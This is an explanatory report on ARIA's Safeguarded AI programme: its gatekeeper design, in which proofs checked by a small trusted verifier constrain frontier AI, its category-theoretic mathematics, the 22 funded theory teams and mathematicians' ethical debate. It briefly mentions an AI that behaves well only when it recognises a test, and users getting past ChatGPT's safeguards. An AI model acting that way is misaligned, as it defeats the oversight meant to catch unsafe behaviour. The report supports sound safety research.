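# Category theorists and formal-methods mathematicians in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

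## What ARIA wanted to build and the mathematics it needed

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk science and technology in the United Kingdom. It grew out of a proposal by its founding director, the software engineer David Dalrymple, better known as "davidad". Dalrymple wanted frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, to act on the world only through a "gatekeeper". The gatekeeper lets through only outputs and controllers that come with a checked, quantitative guarantee of safety. No common mathematical language existed for stating such a guarantee, let alone proving it, for a system as varied as a power grid that involves weather, customers and a neural network. So ARIA began in 2024 by paying mathematicians, many of them category theorists, to design such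 a language.

Parliament set up ARIA through the *Advanced Research And Invention Agency Act 2022*, after the government had announced a plan to put £800 million into an independent funder of advanced research. ARIA is modelled on DARPA, the American defence research agency. It hires technical experts as Programme Directors, for fixed terms of three to five years according to PoliticsHome's *Thinking allowed*, and each one picks a problem and decides how to spend money on it. The UK Government's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023) leaves the list of programmes to ARIA, so ministers have no say in the choice. Someone with an unusual theory of AI safety therefore had to convince rather few people to get a budget for it.

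Before taking the job, Dalrymple worked at Twitter and co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. He published the first version of his programme thesis in February 2024. By the end of the programme, he hoped to show an AI controller or decision tool that beat existing practice on both performance and robustness in at least one narrow field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

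### Why testing seemed insufficient

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's thesis, starts from the two methods AI developers mostly relied on. In an evaluation, testers give a model a finite set of prompts, sample its answers and estimate how often it misbehaves. In red-teaming, skilled users try to provoke the worst output they can. With either method, finding a failure is solid evidence of a problem, but finding none is only weak evidence about the prompts nobody tried. Users also build programs that repeatedly call a model and feed its answers back to it, so a model can face far more situations than any list of questions could cover.

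Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper whose 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, fill in the argument. OpenAI and its testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users found ways round its safety measures within a day of release. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without trouble probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only on the roads where it drove. If other drivers learn to bully it, the figure lapses. The hardest case is a system that recognises the test and behaves well for that reason, since no amount of testing under recognisable conditions would expose it. The paper also points to bridges: about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. (Better steel presumably helped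 too.)

Testing is still useful, and the portfolio proposed in the paper includes both tests that take little effort and proofs that take much more. But Dalrymple also wanted guarantees that bound the probability of harm for every starting condition in an infinite family, whereas an evaluation shows only that harm was rare in a sample.

### The gatekeeper, step by step

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* builds such a guarantee from three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Suppose, for example, that a neural network runs the batteries on a local electricity grid, and must keep the grid's frequency close to 50 hertz while it buys and sells power at a profit. Let x be the deviation from 50 hertz.

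The world model describes how the system and its surroundings can change. Here one line will do:

dx/dt = u + d, with d somewhere between −0.3 and 0.3.

The batteries supply the push u. Customers and weather supply the disturbance d, for which the model gives a range but no probabilities. In the paper's general definition, a world model takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. It returns a set because modellers may not know which distribution is right. If they can defend a single distribution, the set has one member.

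A guarantee needs a world model because harm happens in the world. Without one, it is possible to prove facts about a network's inputs and outputs, such as that a slightly altered input never changes the answer much, but nothing about harms such as blackouts. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on a scale from 0 to 5. Level 1 is a black-box simulator trained on data, level 3 is a causal model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model proved to be a sound simplification of physical law. Level 5 uses no world model and requires safety in all possible worlds.

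The specification defines the behaviour that people will accept. In the grid example, it requires x to stay between −0.5 and 0.5. More generally, a specification assigns each pair of controller and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as a probability of harm, and the stakeholders set the acceptable limit. Dalrymple gives the subtler example of a bound on the probability that someone comes to harm who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing.

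Then somebody has to find a proof. Dalrymple meant to give this job to frontier models themselves, and the reason it might be safe to do so is the certificate, a piece of evidence that is hard to find and easy to check. Take a plain backup controller that always pushes against the deviation, u = −x. A certificate for it is the function h = 0.25 − x², which is positive inside the safe range and negative outside. If h can never fall through zero, the grid never leaves the range. Under the backup controller, h changes at the rate 2x² − 2xd, and adding h to that rate gives

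x² − 2xd + 0.25 = (x − d)² + 0.25 − d².

The square is never negative and d² is at most 0.09, so the total is at least 0.16. This means h is increasing whenever it gets close to zero, and the grid turns back before it reaches the edge. Control engineers call such an h a barrier certificate.

Finding the right h can take much ingenuity or computing, especially when the system has hundreds of variables instead of one, but checking it here took a line of algebra. In the fourth step, a small trusted program checks that algebra. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check proofs. The result is no weaker if the AI that searched for the certificate is opaque or even untrustworthy, because a bad proof fails the check. Dalrymple and colleagues rate verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10 and count only the top three levels as strong guarantees. At those levels,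 the method either bounds the probability of failure or at least bounds how much it has left uncovered.

The last step is deployment. Nobody has proved anything about the neural network, so the gatekeeper lets it control the system only as long as the backup could still take over. Suppose x is 0.4 and the controllers act every tenth of a second. If the network proposes u = 0.5, the worst disturbance brings x to 0.4 + 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.48, which is inside the range, so the gatekeeper allows the action. If the network proposes u = 0.9, the worst case is 0.52, which is outside it, so the backup takes control.

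Engineers had built systems of this kind before the programme began. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) used a neural network to control voltage on a simulated small grid with up to three energy sources. Its backup was a conventional controller for which an algorithm had found a barrier certificate. The system predicts the value of h one step ahead, subtracts the largest error the prediction could contain, and switches to the backup if the result could reach zero. The simulated grid stayed safe even when the researchers attacked the neural controller. *Safeguarded AI* (2024), ARIA's call inviting mathematicians to apply, names training backup controllers as the most promising approach for its own programme.

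The guarantee depends on the world model being accurate, so Dalrymple and colleagues add a monitor that watches for signs that the model is wrong. In the example, it would look for disturbances above 0.3. The algebra above shows that the backup still works for any d up to 0.5, which fits the paper's requirement that backups rest on weaker assumptions than the main controller. The paper also gives a simple way to estimate the effect of model error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million and ten steps a second, this lower bound is 96 per cent over an hour and 42 per cent over a day. The drop is a strong reason to certify short periods and renew the certification, as the paper recommends.

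The framework also drew interest outside ARIA, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" among its research areas. It is much less clear whether anyone can write the world model and the specification for a general-purpose chatbot. The later section on frontier systems covers the objections.

### One framework for many kinds of model

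A realistic version of the one-line grid model would need differential equations for the electricity, a random process for the weather, something like a workflow diagram for repair crews, and the neural network itself. Each kind of model has its own notation, software, proof methods and community, and ARIA saw this fragmentation as part of the problem to solve. Events in one field also affect others. In Dalrymple's example, a lockdown changes demand on the power grid, so a grid operator's model should connect to an epidemiologist's.

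An ontology is a list of the kinds of things in the world and their possible relations. Dalrymple wanted a meta-ontology, a framework in which many ontologies can be written, rather than a single vocabulary for everything an AI might affect. He cited the computer scientist Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that the world's complexity is endless and that people should build in only general methods for capturing it. Ordinary differential equations are a familiar example of a meta-ontology. Physicists and engineers use them to model both grids and planets, although the equations include no concepts specific to either. But they suit little besides smooth, deterministic change.

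ARIA wanted the new framework to host models ranging from Petri nets and partial differential equations to games and large language models. It also asked for several ways to join models of different kinds. One system might switch between modes, as a grid does when it disconnects from the national network. Two systems might run side by side and agree at a shared boundary, or the behaviour of one might set the parameters of another.

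ARIA's precedent for the best case was Edgar Codd's relational model of databases. Before Codd's 1970 paper, programmers generally had to know how a machine stored its data to write a program that used it. Codd treated all data as relations, which are in effect tables, and gave a small set of operations that turn tables into other tables. Because every operation yields a table, users can chain operations freely, and the software can determine how to fetch the answer. The query language SQL grew out of this, and most business software came to rely on it. ARIA hoped for the same with uncertain knowledge instead of settled records. ARIA presents the comparison as an ambition, but it explains why an agency worried about AI went to mathematicians who study composition.

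In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis published in 2026, Dalrymple's successor Ammann makes the case for category theory in particular. Graphs, Petri nets, electronic circuits and program syntax trees are all diagrams in the categorical sense, collections of objects related under specific rules, so one theory of diagrams might apply to all of them.

### The mathematical ideas

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. When one arrow ends where another begins, they compose into a single arrow from the start of the first to the end of the second. In a chain of three arrows, the result is the same whichever neighbouring pair is composed first. Every object also has an arrow to itself that leaves any arrow it is composed with unchanged.

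In a simple example, the objects are weather (sunny or cloudy), solar output (high or low) and supply (short or sufficient), and an arrow is a table of probabilities. The arrow from weather to output gives high output a probability of 0.9 on a sunny day and 0.3 on a cloudy one. The arrow from output to supply gives a shortage a probability of 0.01 when output is high and 0.2 when it is low. Composing the arrows means summing over the two levels of output, so the probability of a shortage on a cloudy day is 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.143. One team could build the first table and another the second, and the composite would follow with no further modelling, provided that weather affects supply only through solar output. Researchers call a method compositional when facts about the whole follow from facts about the parts and how they join.

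A functor translates one category into another. It sends objects to objects and arrows to arrows, and it preserves composition, so translating a composite gives the same result as composing the translations. Discarding the numbers in the tables and keeping only which outcomes are possible is a functor, because an outcome is possible for the whole chain exactly when some possible path leads to it. Keeping only the most likely outcome at each stage is not a functor, because it does not preserve composition. Suppose output is high with probability 0.4, and medium or low with probability 0.3 each, and the grid imports power unless output is high. Taking the most likely outcome at each stage gives a forecast of high output and no imports, although the probability of imports is 0.6. To simplify a model piece by piece and trust the simplified whole, one needs a simplification that is a functor.

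String diagrams put compositions on paper. Boxes stand for processes and wires for what passes between them. Joining boxes end to end means doing one after another, and placing them in parallel means doing them side by side. Take two substations, each with a sensor (f and g) that feeds a controller (k and l). Write ∘ for "after" and ⊗ for "beside". Then

(k ∘ f) ⊗ (l ∘ g) = (k ⊗ l) ∘ (f ⊗ g).

The left side builds each substation and then pairs them, while the right side pairs the sensors, pairs the controllers and connects the two pairs. In symbols this is an equation that somebody has to remember, but it needs no proof when drawn, because both sides are the same two rows of boxes. Such a drawing is itself a mathematical expression, which a computer can store, compare and rewrite.

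In a Petri net, tokens sit in places, and transitions move them. A grid with two empty batteries, one charged battery and one unit of surplus power would have two tokens in the place "empty", one in "charged" and one in "surplus". When the transition "charge" fires, it removes one token from "empty" and one from "surplus" and adds one to "charged". This leaves one empty battery, two charged ones and no surplus, so "charge" cannot fire again until more surplus arrives. The transition "discharge" moves a token from "charged" to "empty" and adds one to "delivered". Neither transition changes the total number of empty and charged batteries, so a modeller can tell without running the net that the total stays at three through any sequence of events. Modellers also use Petri nets for chemical reactions, with molecules as tokens, and for epidemics, with people as tokens, and they can add random delays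 to the transitions.

Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty to which no probability can be given. In the cloudy-day example, engineers might know only that the probability of a shortage at low output lies between 0.1 and 0.3, with no grounds for favouring any part of that range. The overall probability of a shortage then lies between 0.073 and 0.213. If the specification caps this probability at 0.15, someone who assumes the midpoint of 0.2 for low output gets 0.143 and approves the grid. A gatekeeper that must cover every possibility refuses, because the probability could exceed the limit. Mathematicians represent such a state of knowledge by a credal set, a set of probability distributions that is convex, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member.

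This last idea is important to the programme, though its arithmetic is simple. ARIA held that probability alone did not account for enough uncertainty for safety work, and required a guarantee to hold for every model in a class. Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same approach to people, so a world model need not predict what each person will do if the proof covers everything they might do. However, guarantees are hard to obtain for wide sets of possibilities, and requiring one to cover every possibility would rule out almost any action.

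For the categorical ideas, Fong and Spivak's *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (2018) is a full introduction that assumes no category theory.

### The theory of change and the original plan

A working gatekeeper for batteries would not by itself make frontier AI safe. Dalrymple's larger hope was to make cooperation a viable strategy for AI developers. He modelled AI development as a game in which each of two players either races ahead with mainstream methods or restricts its strongest AI to systems with quantitative guarantees. Restricting AI costs a player money while the research lasts. According to the thesis, cooperation becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by being the only one to abandon it, if the research takes under 15 years and restricted AI meanwhile yields over 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI.

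The thresholds follow from a discounting argument. Suppose restraint earns a fraction a of the normal return for T years and the full return afterwards, and future returns are discounted at 5.33 per cent a year, the American interest rate that Dalrymple used. Restraint is then worth 1 − (1 − a)(1 − 1.0533⁻ᵀ) of the unrestrained total. Dalrymple argues that the least confident assumption about accidents gives them even odds, so a player who races can expect roughly half of the total. Restraint is the better reply to restraint once it is worth more than that. He put the prevailing view in 2024 at 30 years and 3 per cent, which gives 23 per cent of the total, and the view after a successful programme at 13 years and 6 per cent, which gives 54 per cent. The stated thresholds, 15 years and 5 per cent, give 49 per cent, just under the half required. Near that point, shortening the research by one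 year raises the value of restraint about as much as earning five more percentage points of the normal return during the research.

Once the line is crossed, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which both players do best by cooperating but each will cooperate only if it trusts the other. The result also depends heavily on the assumed odds of an accident. Dalrymple's sensitivity analysis shows that when the players think an accident unlikely, the game turns back into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. So although mathematics could reduce what players give up by holding back, they would still need to believe that racing is dangerous.

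Dalrymple designed each part of the programme to address a particular doubt. The languages and tools were meant to show that real-world safety could be formally specified, the machine-learning work that a provably safe controller could compete, and the applications that people would use one. Most of the budgets appear in the separate funding calls, including ARIA (2024) for applications and ARIA (2025) for machine learning. The itemised sums come to £38.2 million, which left about £21 million for everything else.

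| Strand | ARIA's label | Task | Planned budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | TA1.1 | Design the languages and define their meaning | Up to £3.5m in the first year, then about £1.9m |
| Software | TA1.2, TA1.3 | Build the database, proof checker and user interface | Out of the remaining £21m |
| Social science | TA1.4 | Develop ways for affected people to set acceptable risks | Out of the remaining £21m |
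| Machine learning | TA2 | Train AI to write models, find certificates and produce controllers | £1m for up to five teams, then £18m for one organisation |
| Applications | TA3 | Show that the workflow pays in a real industry | £5.4m, then £8.4m |

Dalrymple planned to publish the theory and the software openly, so that rival companies or states could check each other's certificates. He planned to keep the machine-learning work under tight security, because a method for making AI reliably meet any specification would also help people with bad specifications. ARIA scheduled the theory first, reasoning that most of the thesis depended on whether attempts at the new languages made progress. It asked mathematicians for proposals on 11 April 2024.

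## The 2024 call for mathematicians and the 22 teams it funded

Applicants had until noon on 28 May, a little under seven weeks, to propose part of a language that had yet to be designed. ARIA wanted both a syntax, the rules for writing a model in a form that a computer can store and compare, and a semantics, which defines the mathematical object each written model stands for. One lead author would later combine the teams' results into a single, dissertation-length definition of the language for programmers to work from.

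### What the language had to express

ARIA listed more than twenty kinds of model and hoped to cover many of them, if not all. The list included Petri nets, differential equations with and without random terms, games with many players, and several kinds of Markov process (a random process whose next step depends only on its present state). It also included hybrid systems, which change smoothly between sudden jumps, and the diagrams statisticians use to record causes and effects. Large language models counted as probabilistic programs because they draw each word at random, given the words so far. ARIA cared more about how concisely the language could describe a system than about how fast a computer could analyse it.

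A model also had to combine probability with nondeterminism, where several outcomes are possible with unknown odds, and with partiality, where there may be no outcome at all. At least one applicant was puzzled by partiality, and ARIA explained that a program might never finish or a set of assumptions might contradict itself. Suppose scheduling software sends out repair crew A with probability 0.6 and crew B with probability 0.3, and otherwise hangs. The probabilities add to 0.9, and the missing 0.1 is the chance that no crew goes out. Mathematicians call this a subprobability distribution. If the engineers also don't know which of two versions of the software is running, they need a set of such distributions, which is close to the credal sets that ARIA suggested as a baseline.

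ARIA's candidate mathematics for joining models included lax colimits and lax limits. A colimit is category theory's general way of gluing things together. If a grid can run either connected to the national network or on its own, an ordinary colimit would treat each connected state and the disconnected state it turns into as the same state, so the model would lose the event of disconnecting. A lax colimit keeps both states and adds an arrow from one to the other, which can represent the switch. A limit picks out combinations of states that fit together. For two substations on one cable, an ordinary limit might consist of the pairs of states in which both report the same load. A lax limit replaces equality with arrows such as "is at most", so each load might instead have to stay at or below a common ceiling.

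Proofs about a full physical description of a grid would rarely be feasible, so verifiers work on simplified models. The language therefore needed ways to state what a simplification preserves. A sound abstraction allows everything the detailed model can do and possibly more. If the simple model never has a blackout, neither does the detailed one, but the simple model may have blackouts that the detailed one doesn't. An approximation may leave out some of the detailed model's behaviour, but it comes with a bound on the error. If the two models never differ by more than 0.01 in the probability of any event, and the simple one gives a blackout a probability of at most 0.02, the detailed one gives it at most 0.03.

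The properties to prove were "universally quantified disjunctions of conjunctions of linear inequalities between probabilities", in ARIA's words, with the probabilities taken at different points in time. An example is easier to read:

For every starting state, either P(blackout at noon) ≤ 0.001 and P(blackout at 6 pm) ≤ 0.002, or P(alarm at 11 am) ≥ 0.99.

"For every" is the universal quantifier, "or" is the disjunction and "and" is the conjunction. A specification of this kind can express trade-offs between safeguards, which a single cap on the probability of harm can't.

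ARIA wanted the language to support at least two kinds of certificate and to have room for more. Its examples included barrier functions that a neural network computes, the logs of automated solvers, and branch-and-bound trees. A branch-and-bound tree records how a solver split a hard question into easy ones. Suppose the claim is that x(1 − x) never exceeds 0.4 when x is between 0 and 1. Replacing each factor by its largest value over the whole range gives an upper bound of 1 × 1 = 1, which is too high to prove the claim. If the solver splits the range into quarters, the same method gives bounds of 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25, which prove it. The checker only has to multiply four pairs of numbers, because the solver has already found a split that works.

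ARIA also wanted the language to represent a neural network of 100 million parameters, small even by 2024 standards, without treating it as a black box, so that a proof could use the network's internal structure. Changing one component of a model was to require only a correspondingly small change to the certificate, so that adding a solar farm, for example, would not mean proving the whole grid safe again.

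ARIA did not insist on decidability, as many verification researchers would. A problem is decidable if some algorithm always answers yes or no correctly, and much work on automatic verification sticks to decidable problems. In its answers to applicants, ARIA was willing to give up decidability for a more expressive language because it expected AI systems to search for the proofs. That search may fail even when the system is safe, and the gatekeeper would then reject a good controller.

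### One subproblem per team

Hardly anyone knows all of this mathematics, and ARIA told applicants they didn't need to be familiar with every concept on the list. It ruled out proposals that claimed to solve everything. Each team had to choose one "plausibly critical" problem, meaning that the best plan for the whole language might well require solving it, although no such plan existed yet.

ARIA also listed themes it would welcome, including string diagrams, generalised Petri nets, imprecise probability, temporal logics, functorial semantics and fibrations. Temporal logics express claims about when things happen. Functorial semantics uses a functor to assign meanings, so that the meaning of a composite model follows from the meanings of its parts. A fibration is a family of categories indexed by another category. For example, it might assign to each system the collection of properties that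 can be stated about it, with rules for transferring those properties between systems when one maps to another. ARIA was open to other approaches, but was unlikely to fund any that conflicted with probabilistic or causal modelling.

Applicants had to define success by formal criteria that could in principle be encoded in a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Asked what this meant for designing a language, ARIA said applicants should state the theorems they hoped to prove. They also had to compare two or three approaches to the problem. An ideal answer might start from three variations on a new idea, show that one is worse, and leave the choice between the other two open. ARIA preferred people who would spend most of their time on the project, and it said it would consider paying for over 80 per cent of a senior academic's time. It also invited people who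 make videos and tutorials and could explain the more arcane ideas to engineers.

The "plausibly critical" test is weak, because twenty problems could each pass it and still not add up to a language, even if all were solved. ARIA knew this and planned the first phase, which ran to September 2025, as exploration. A smaller second phase would concentrate on one solution. During the first phase, the teams had to meet every quarter to look for ways to make their abstractions compatible. They also had to publish papers under a Creative Commons Attribution licence, release software under either the MIT or Apache 2 licence, and promise not to assert any patents aggressively.

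Twice a year ARIA would also run a confidential survey of all the programme's Creators, the people and teams it funds. It wanted to know whether other theory teams were using a team's results, whether that team was using theirs, how collaborative its peers found it, and whether anyone outside the programme was excited by its work. The answers were meant to approximate a team's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. If the teams joined one at a time in random order, a team's Shapley value would be the average amount its arrival added to the worth of the whole. Suppose a usable language needs a theory of composition, which only team A has, and a logic for certificates, which B and C can both supply. Team A completes the language in four of the six possible orders, whenever it doesn't come first, so its share is two thirds. B completes it only in the order A, B, C, and C only in the order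 A, C, B, so each gets a sixth.

That rewards teams for producing something others need and nobody else has. But a survey of colleagues gives a rough estimate of that value, and would probably undervalue a result whose use became clear only years later.

### Applicants and awards

ARIA skipped its usual preliminary stage of short concept papers and went straight to reviewing full proposals. Outside experts and ARIA staff reviewed them, and the Programme Director, Dalrymple, recommended a selection that would balance the portfolio. Applicants from abroad had to explain how their work would benefit the UK, and ARIA compared each with the next best British alternative.

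ARIA has not published how many people applied to this call, and outsiders cannot use the Freedom of Information Act to find out because ARIA is exempt from it, according to ARIA's *Reporting and policies*. Across all its programmes, ARIA (2025) counted 1,714 proposals and 82 funded teams in 2024, or about one team for every 21 proposals, but the rate for this call could have been quite different.

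ARIA had expected to make 10 to 16 awards but funded 22 projects. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2024) lists the Safeguarded AI grants it signed between 13 August and 27 September 2024, and almost all the recipients are institutions with a theory project. One Oxford grant appears twice with the same date and amount. If it is counted once, the list has 21 grants worth £5.26 million before VAT, well above the £3.5 million, including VAT, that ARIA had planned for the first year. The largest grant runs for two years instead of one, but the total is still about £4.9 million if only half of that grant is counted. The true total may be higher, because the list contains no grant to the company Hashberg, which leads one of the projects.

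Half the grants were worth £230,434 or less. The smallest, £51,560, went to an individual. The University of Oxford's *ARIA-funded research projects set to facilitate advancements in AI* gives figures for three projects: £682,000 for Sam Staton's work on categorical probability, £234,000 for Alessandro Abate's on certifying AI agents and £85,000 for Nobuko Yoshida's on communication protocols. ARIA's figures for Abate's and Yoshida's grants are a few thousand pounds higher.

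### The projects

ARIA lists its 22 theory projects without sorting them. This report groups them by tradition below, and a few could go in either of two groups.

| Tradition | Lead and institution | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Category theory and semantics | Ohad Kammar, Edinburgh | A calculus for random processes, based on quasi-Borel spaces |
| Category theory and semantics | Fabio Zanasi, University College London | Complete rules for string diagrams of random processes |
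| Category theory and semantics | David Jaz Myers, Topos Research UK | Double categorical systems theory, for building models with many stakeholders |
| Category theory and semantics | Matteo Capucci, independent | A logic that relates different specification languages |
| Category theory and semantics | David Corfield, independent | Conceptual tools from modal logic, type theory and causality |
| Category theory and semantics | Filippo Bonchi, Pisa | Ways to measure and bound differences in systems' behaviour |
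| Category theory and semantics | Jade Master and Zans Mihejevs, Glasgow Lab for AI Verification (Glaive) | A type theory for programming directly with categorical ideas |
| Category theory and semantics | Sam Staton, Oxford | Categorical and imprecise probability for world models |
| Category theory and semantics | Amar Hadzihasanovic, Tallinn | Petri nets that switch between modes |
| Category theory and semantics | Pawel Sobocinski, Tallinn | String diagrams that combine logic with probability |
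| Category theory and semantics | Nicola Gambino, Manchester | The theory of profunctors, a generalisation of functors |
| Verification and programming languages | Alessandro Abate, Oxford | Certificates that cover more than one model or specification |
| Verification and programming languages | Radu Calinescu, York | One framework for defining and verifying many random models |
| Verification and programming languages | Ekaterina Komendantskaya, Southampton and Heriot-Watt, and Robert Atkey, Strathclyde | A quantitative logic linking machine-learning components to physical systems |
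| Verification and programming languages | Nobuko Yoshida, Oxford | Probabilistic protocols for communicating components |
| Verification and programming languages | Alexandra Silva, University College London and Cornell | A logic for programs that use randomness and run concurrently |
| Verification and programming languages | Alex Kavvos, Bristol | A modal logic that records evidence for changes of state |
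| Verification and programming languages | Mirco Giacobbe, Birmingham | Supermartingale certificates for behaviour over time |
| Verification and programming languages | Stefano Gogioso, Hashberg | Methods from quantum simulation for verifying neural networks |
| Verification and programming languages | Vineet Rajani and Dominic Orchard, Kent | Types that bound the costs of programs using randomness |
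| Learning theory | Vanessa Kosoy, Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) | Guarantees for learners with partly specified hypotheses |
| Complex systems | Fernando Rosas, Sussex | Finding the right level of detail for a world model |

Some people belonged to more than one team. Capucci also worked on Komendantskaya and Atkey's logic, Abate on Giacobbe's certificates, and Giacobbe on Gogioso's algorithms. Owen Lynch belonged to both the Topos and the Staton teams. Because the teams had so many separate vocabularies to reconcile, sharing a member probably helped more than a quarterly meeting. Teams could also change the problem they were working on if they discussed it with Dalrymple. Kavvos's project began as "Two-dimensional Kripke Semantics and World Models" and appears in ARIA's later list as "Event Structures as World Models". By the time of that list, ARIA had closed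 seven of the other projects.

Few of the projects are mainly about neural networks. This fits the gatekeeper design, which needs no proof about the powerful AI itself.

The call drew in people from outside the usual university departments. Corfield is a philosopher, and he and Capucci took part as independent researchers. Two projects came from Tallinn in Estonia and one from Pisa, while Kosoy's belongs to ALTER, a non-profit in Israel. Myers, Lynch and Sophie Libkind were at the Topos Institute, a centre for category theory in Berkeley, when they wrote their proposal. Baez (2025) reports in *Category Theorists in AI* that the grant led them to move to Britain and join a second branch, Topos UK. ARIA paid £475,116 to Topos UK and £304,866 to Topos in the United States.

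### Why people joined or stayed out

Hirsh's *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary* describes an earlier meeting between AI safety researchers and category theorists, held in May 2021, which grew out of exchanges with researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-safety group in California. But ARIA brought money for a large part of category theory at once. It also wanted the foundations developed first, which is rare among customers for applied category theory.

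*Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?* (Wolchover, 2026), an essay in *Quanta Magazine*, describes how category theorists have struggled to find users for their work elsewhere. More than 100 mathematicians now try to model real systems with categories, and many of their colleagues doubt the value of doing so. Capucci told Wolchover that it was "a bit true" that they were underdogs whom nobody liked. They have made no headway in climate science, partly because the existing models work well enough despite being loosely patched together. Hadzihasanovic said that when the mathematicians offer to rebuild a model from first principles, the modellers usually ask how long it will take. Even StockFlow, a categorical software package for modelling epidemics, has yet to spread among epidemiologists. Safe AI control of a whole power grid may have been an easier place for the programme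 to start because there was no established method to replace.

John Baez, a mathematical physicist who helped found applied category theory, was one of those who stayed out. In 2011 he had called for "green" mathematics that would help people understand the biosphere, and Wolchover found that many people entered the field out of the same concern for the environment. In February 2025 Baez wrote that applied category theorists were flocking to AI "because that's where the money is". He avoided it because he disliked hot topics and because he thought AI was mainly making rich and powerful people richer and more powerful. He also described Symbolica, a start-up that raised $30 million after category theorists reshaped its plans. By his account, its founder never quite believed in the new direction and later fired some of the category theorists.

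In the discussion under Baez's post, the mathematician Tom Leinster was suspicious of ARIA's management-speak and its apparent links to the military and intelligence world, having read that it was meant to be a British DARPA. Corfield, who was already working on the programme, replied that it had mostly been "great fun" and that he had seen no cause for suspicion. His answer is reassuring about daily work on the programme but doesn't show who will use the results.

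Baez returned to the subject that August, when 50 category theorists and software engineers from the programme met in Bristol. In *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, Baez (2025) described their goal as a mathematical box for a powerful genie and admitted to "profoundly mixed emotions". A reader, Colin Rust, pointed out that almost any safety technique may also make AI more capable, but that people who aim at safety are still more likely to promote it than people who don't. Baez agreed that it was safer, on average, for category theorists to work on safeguards than on AI's capabilities, and was glad that ARIA was paying for work on safeguards. But he objected that they had other choices, such as measuring biodiversity, as Leinster once did, or helping epidemiologists, as Baez was doing. They could even do only safe and beautiful things such as the mathematics of music, although he felt that if he did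 so he would be shirking his responsibility.

Capucci replied that the programme was really "next-gen control theory". It would use machine learning to run processes where mistakes are dangerous, which Capucci thought was the part of AI most likely to do good soon. Human experts still do most of the balancing of electricity grids, for example, and much of the move to green energy depends on doing it well. Most of the ingredients already existed, but combining them was new. On this account, one could join without believing in superintelligence. Dalrymple, in an interview that Baez quoted, said he was trying to make use of AI too powerful to release but not yet too clever to contain. The two descriptions are compatible because the same toolkit could serve both purposes, but this meant that a mathematician who wanted only to balance grids was also helping Dalrymple build a way to contain powerful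 AI.

Neither Baez nor Capucci denied that people could misuse the work. Capucci argued that category theory is too abstract for mathematicians to rule out bad applications, and that hiding in an ivory tower would waste the privilege and resources society has given them. He thought they should instead encourage good uses and be politically active. ARIA's open licences strengthen his point about bad applications, since they let anyone use the software for any purpose. But mathematicians can still make a bad use more or less likely, or make it happen sooner, by choosing what to develop, and this was the choice Baez cared about. Julian Rohrhuber, whose response Baez had posted in February, cited a paper by Phillip Rogaway that compares cryptographers to nuclear physicists after the war and argues that cryptographers cannot escape ethical responsibility for their work. Rohrhuber thought category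 theorists' work on AI was a strong case of the same kind, because AI is involved in "an arms race of sorts".

Baez's own work is the best evidence for Capucci's view. He and his colleagues had developed structured and decorated cospans, which describe open systems that can be joined at their boundaries, and his team uses them to model epidemics. Baez acknowledged that these cospans also helped inspire Myers's double operadic theory of systems, which by then seemed likely to play a large part in ARIA's programme.

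## The double operadic theory of systems, for building large models from small ones

Baez's cospans describe how to join open systems. A verifier also needs to compare systems, for example to check that a simple model of a grid is a fair summary of a detailed one. In *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (2025), Sophie Libkind and David Jaz Myers put joining and comparing into one mathematical structure. This structure, known as DOTS, became the common core of the theory strand when ARIA narrowed the programme later that year.

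An operad is a collection of operations, each with several inputs and one output, in which the output of one operation can serve as an input to another. Wiring diagrams form an operad. One diagram combines a sensor, a controller and a battery into a substation, and another combines several substations into a district. Category theorists had already used operads to compose systems, as well as categories whose arrows are systems, each with an input side and an output side. Libkind and Myers argue that both approaches leave out maps between systems, which a theory needs to describe how systems behave or to express that they are safe. "Double" refers to the structure that adds these maps.

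A system may be a set of differential equations to an engineer, a Petri net to an epidemiologist, and an automaton to a computer scientist. Libkind and Myers list the questions that each of these people has to answer (What is an interface? How do systems connect? When does one system simulate another?) and study the structure that all the answers share, rather than settling on a single definition of "system".

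### Interfaces, interactions and systems

An interface is everything about a system that its surroundings can affect or observe. A grid battery might have one input, the command to charge or discharge, and one output, the reading on its meter. The battery's chemistry isn't part of the interface, so two batteries with different chemistries can have the same interface.

An interaction turns one interface into another. The inner interface usually combines those of several components, and the outer interface is whatever the wiring leaves exposed. For example, "Send the controller's output to the battery's command, and show only the meter reading" is an interaction. It doesn't specify a particular controller or battery, so an engineer can store it and prove things about it before either exists. Interactions also compose, so wiring substations into districts and then districts into a national grid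 amounts to one larger wiring of substations into a grid.

Each system has an interface, and applying an interaction to a system produces a new system on the outer interface. To wire up several components, a modeller first places them side by side without connecting them, which Libkind and Myers call the parallel product and write as ∥. To build a substation, the modeller forms controller ∥ battery, whose interface has the inputs and outputs of both, and then applies the wiring to it. The result is another system, just as Codd's operations on tables produced tables, so it can be used in a larger wiring.

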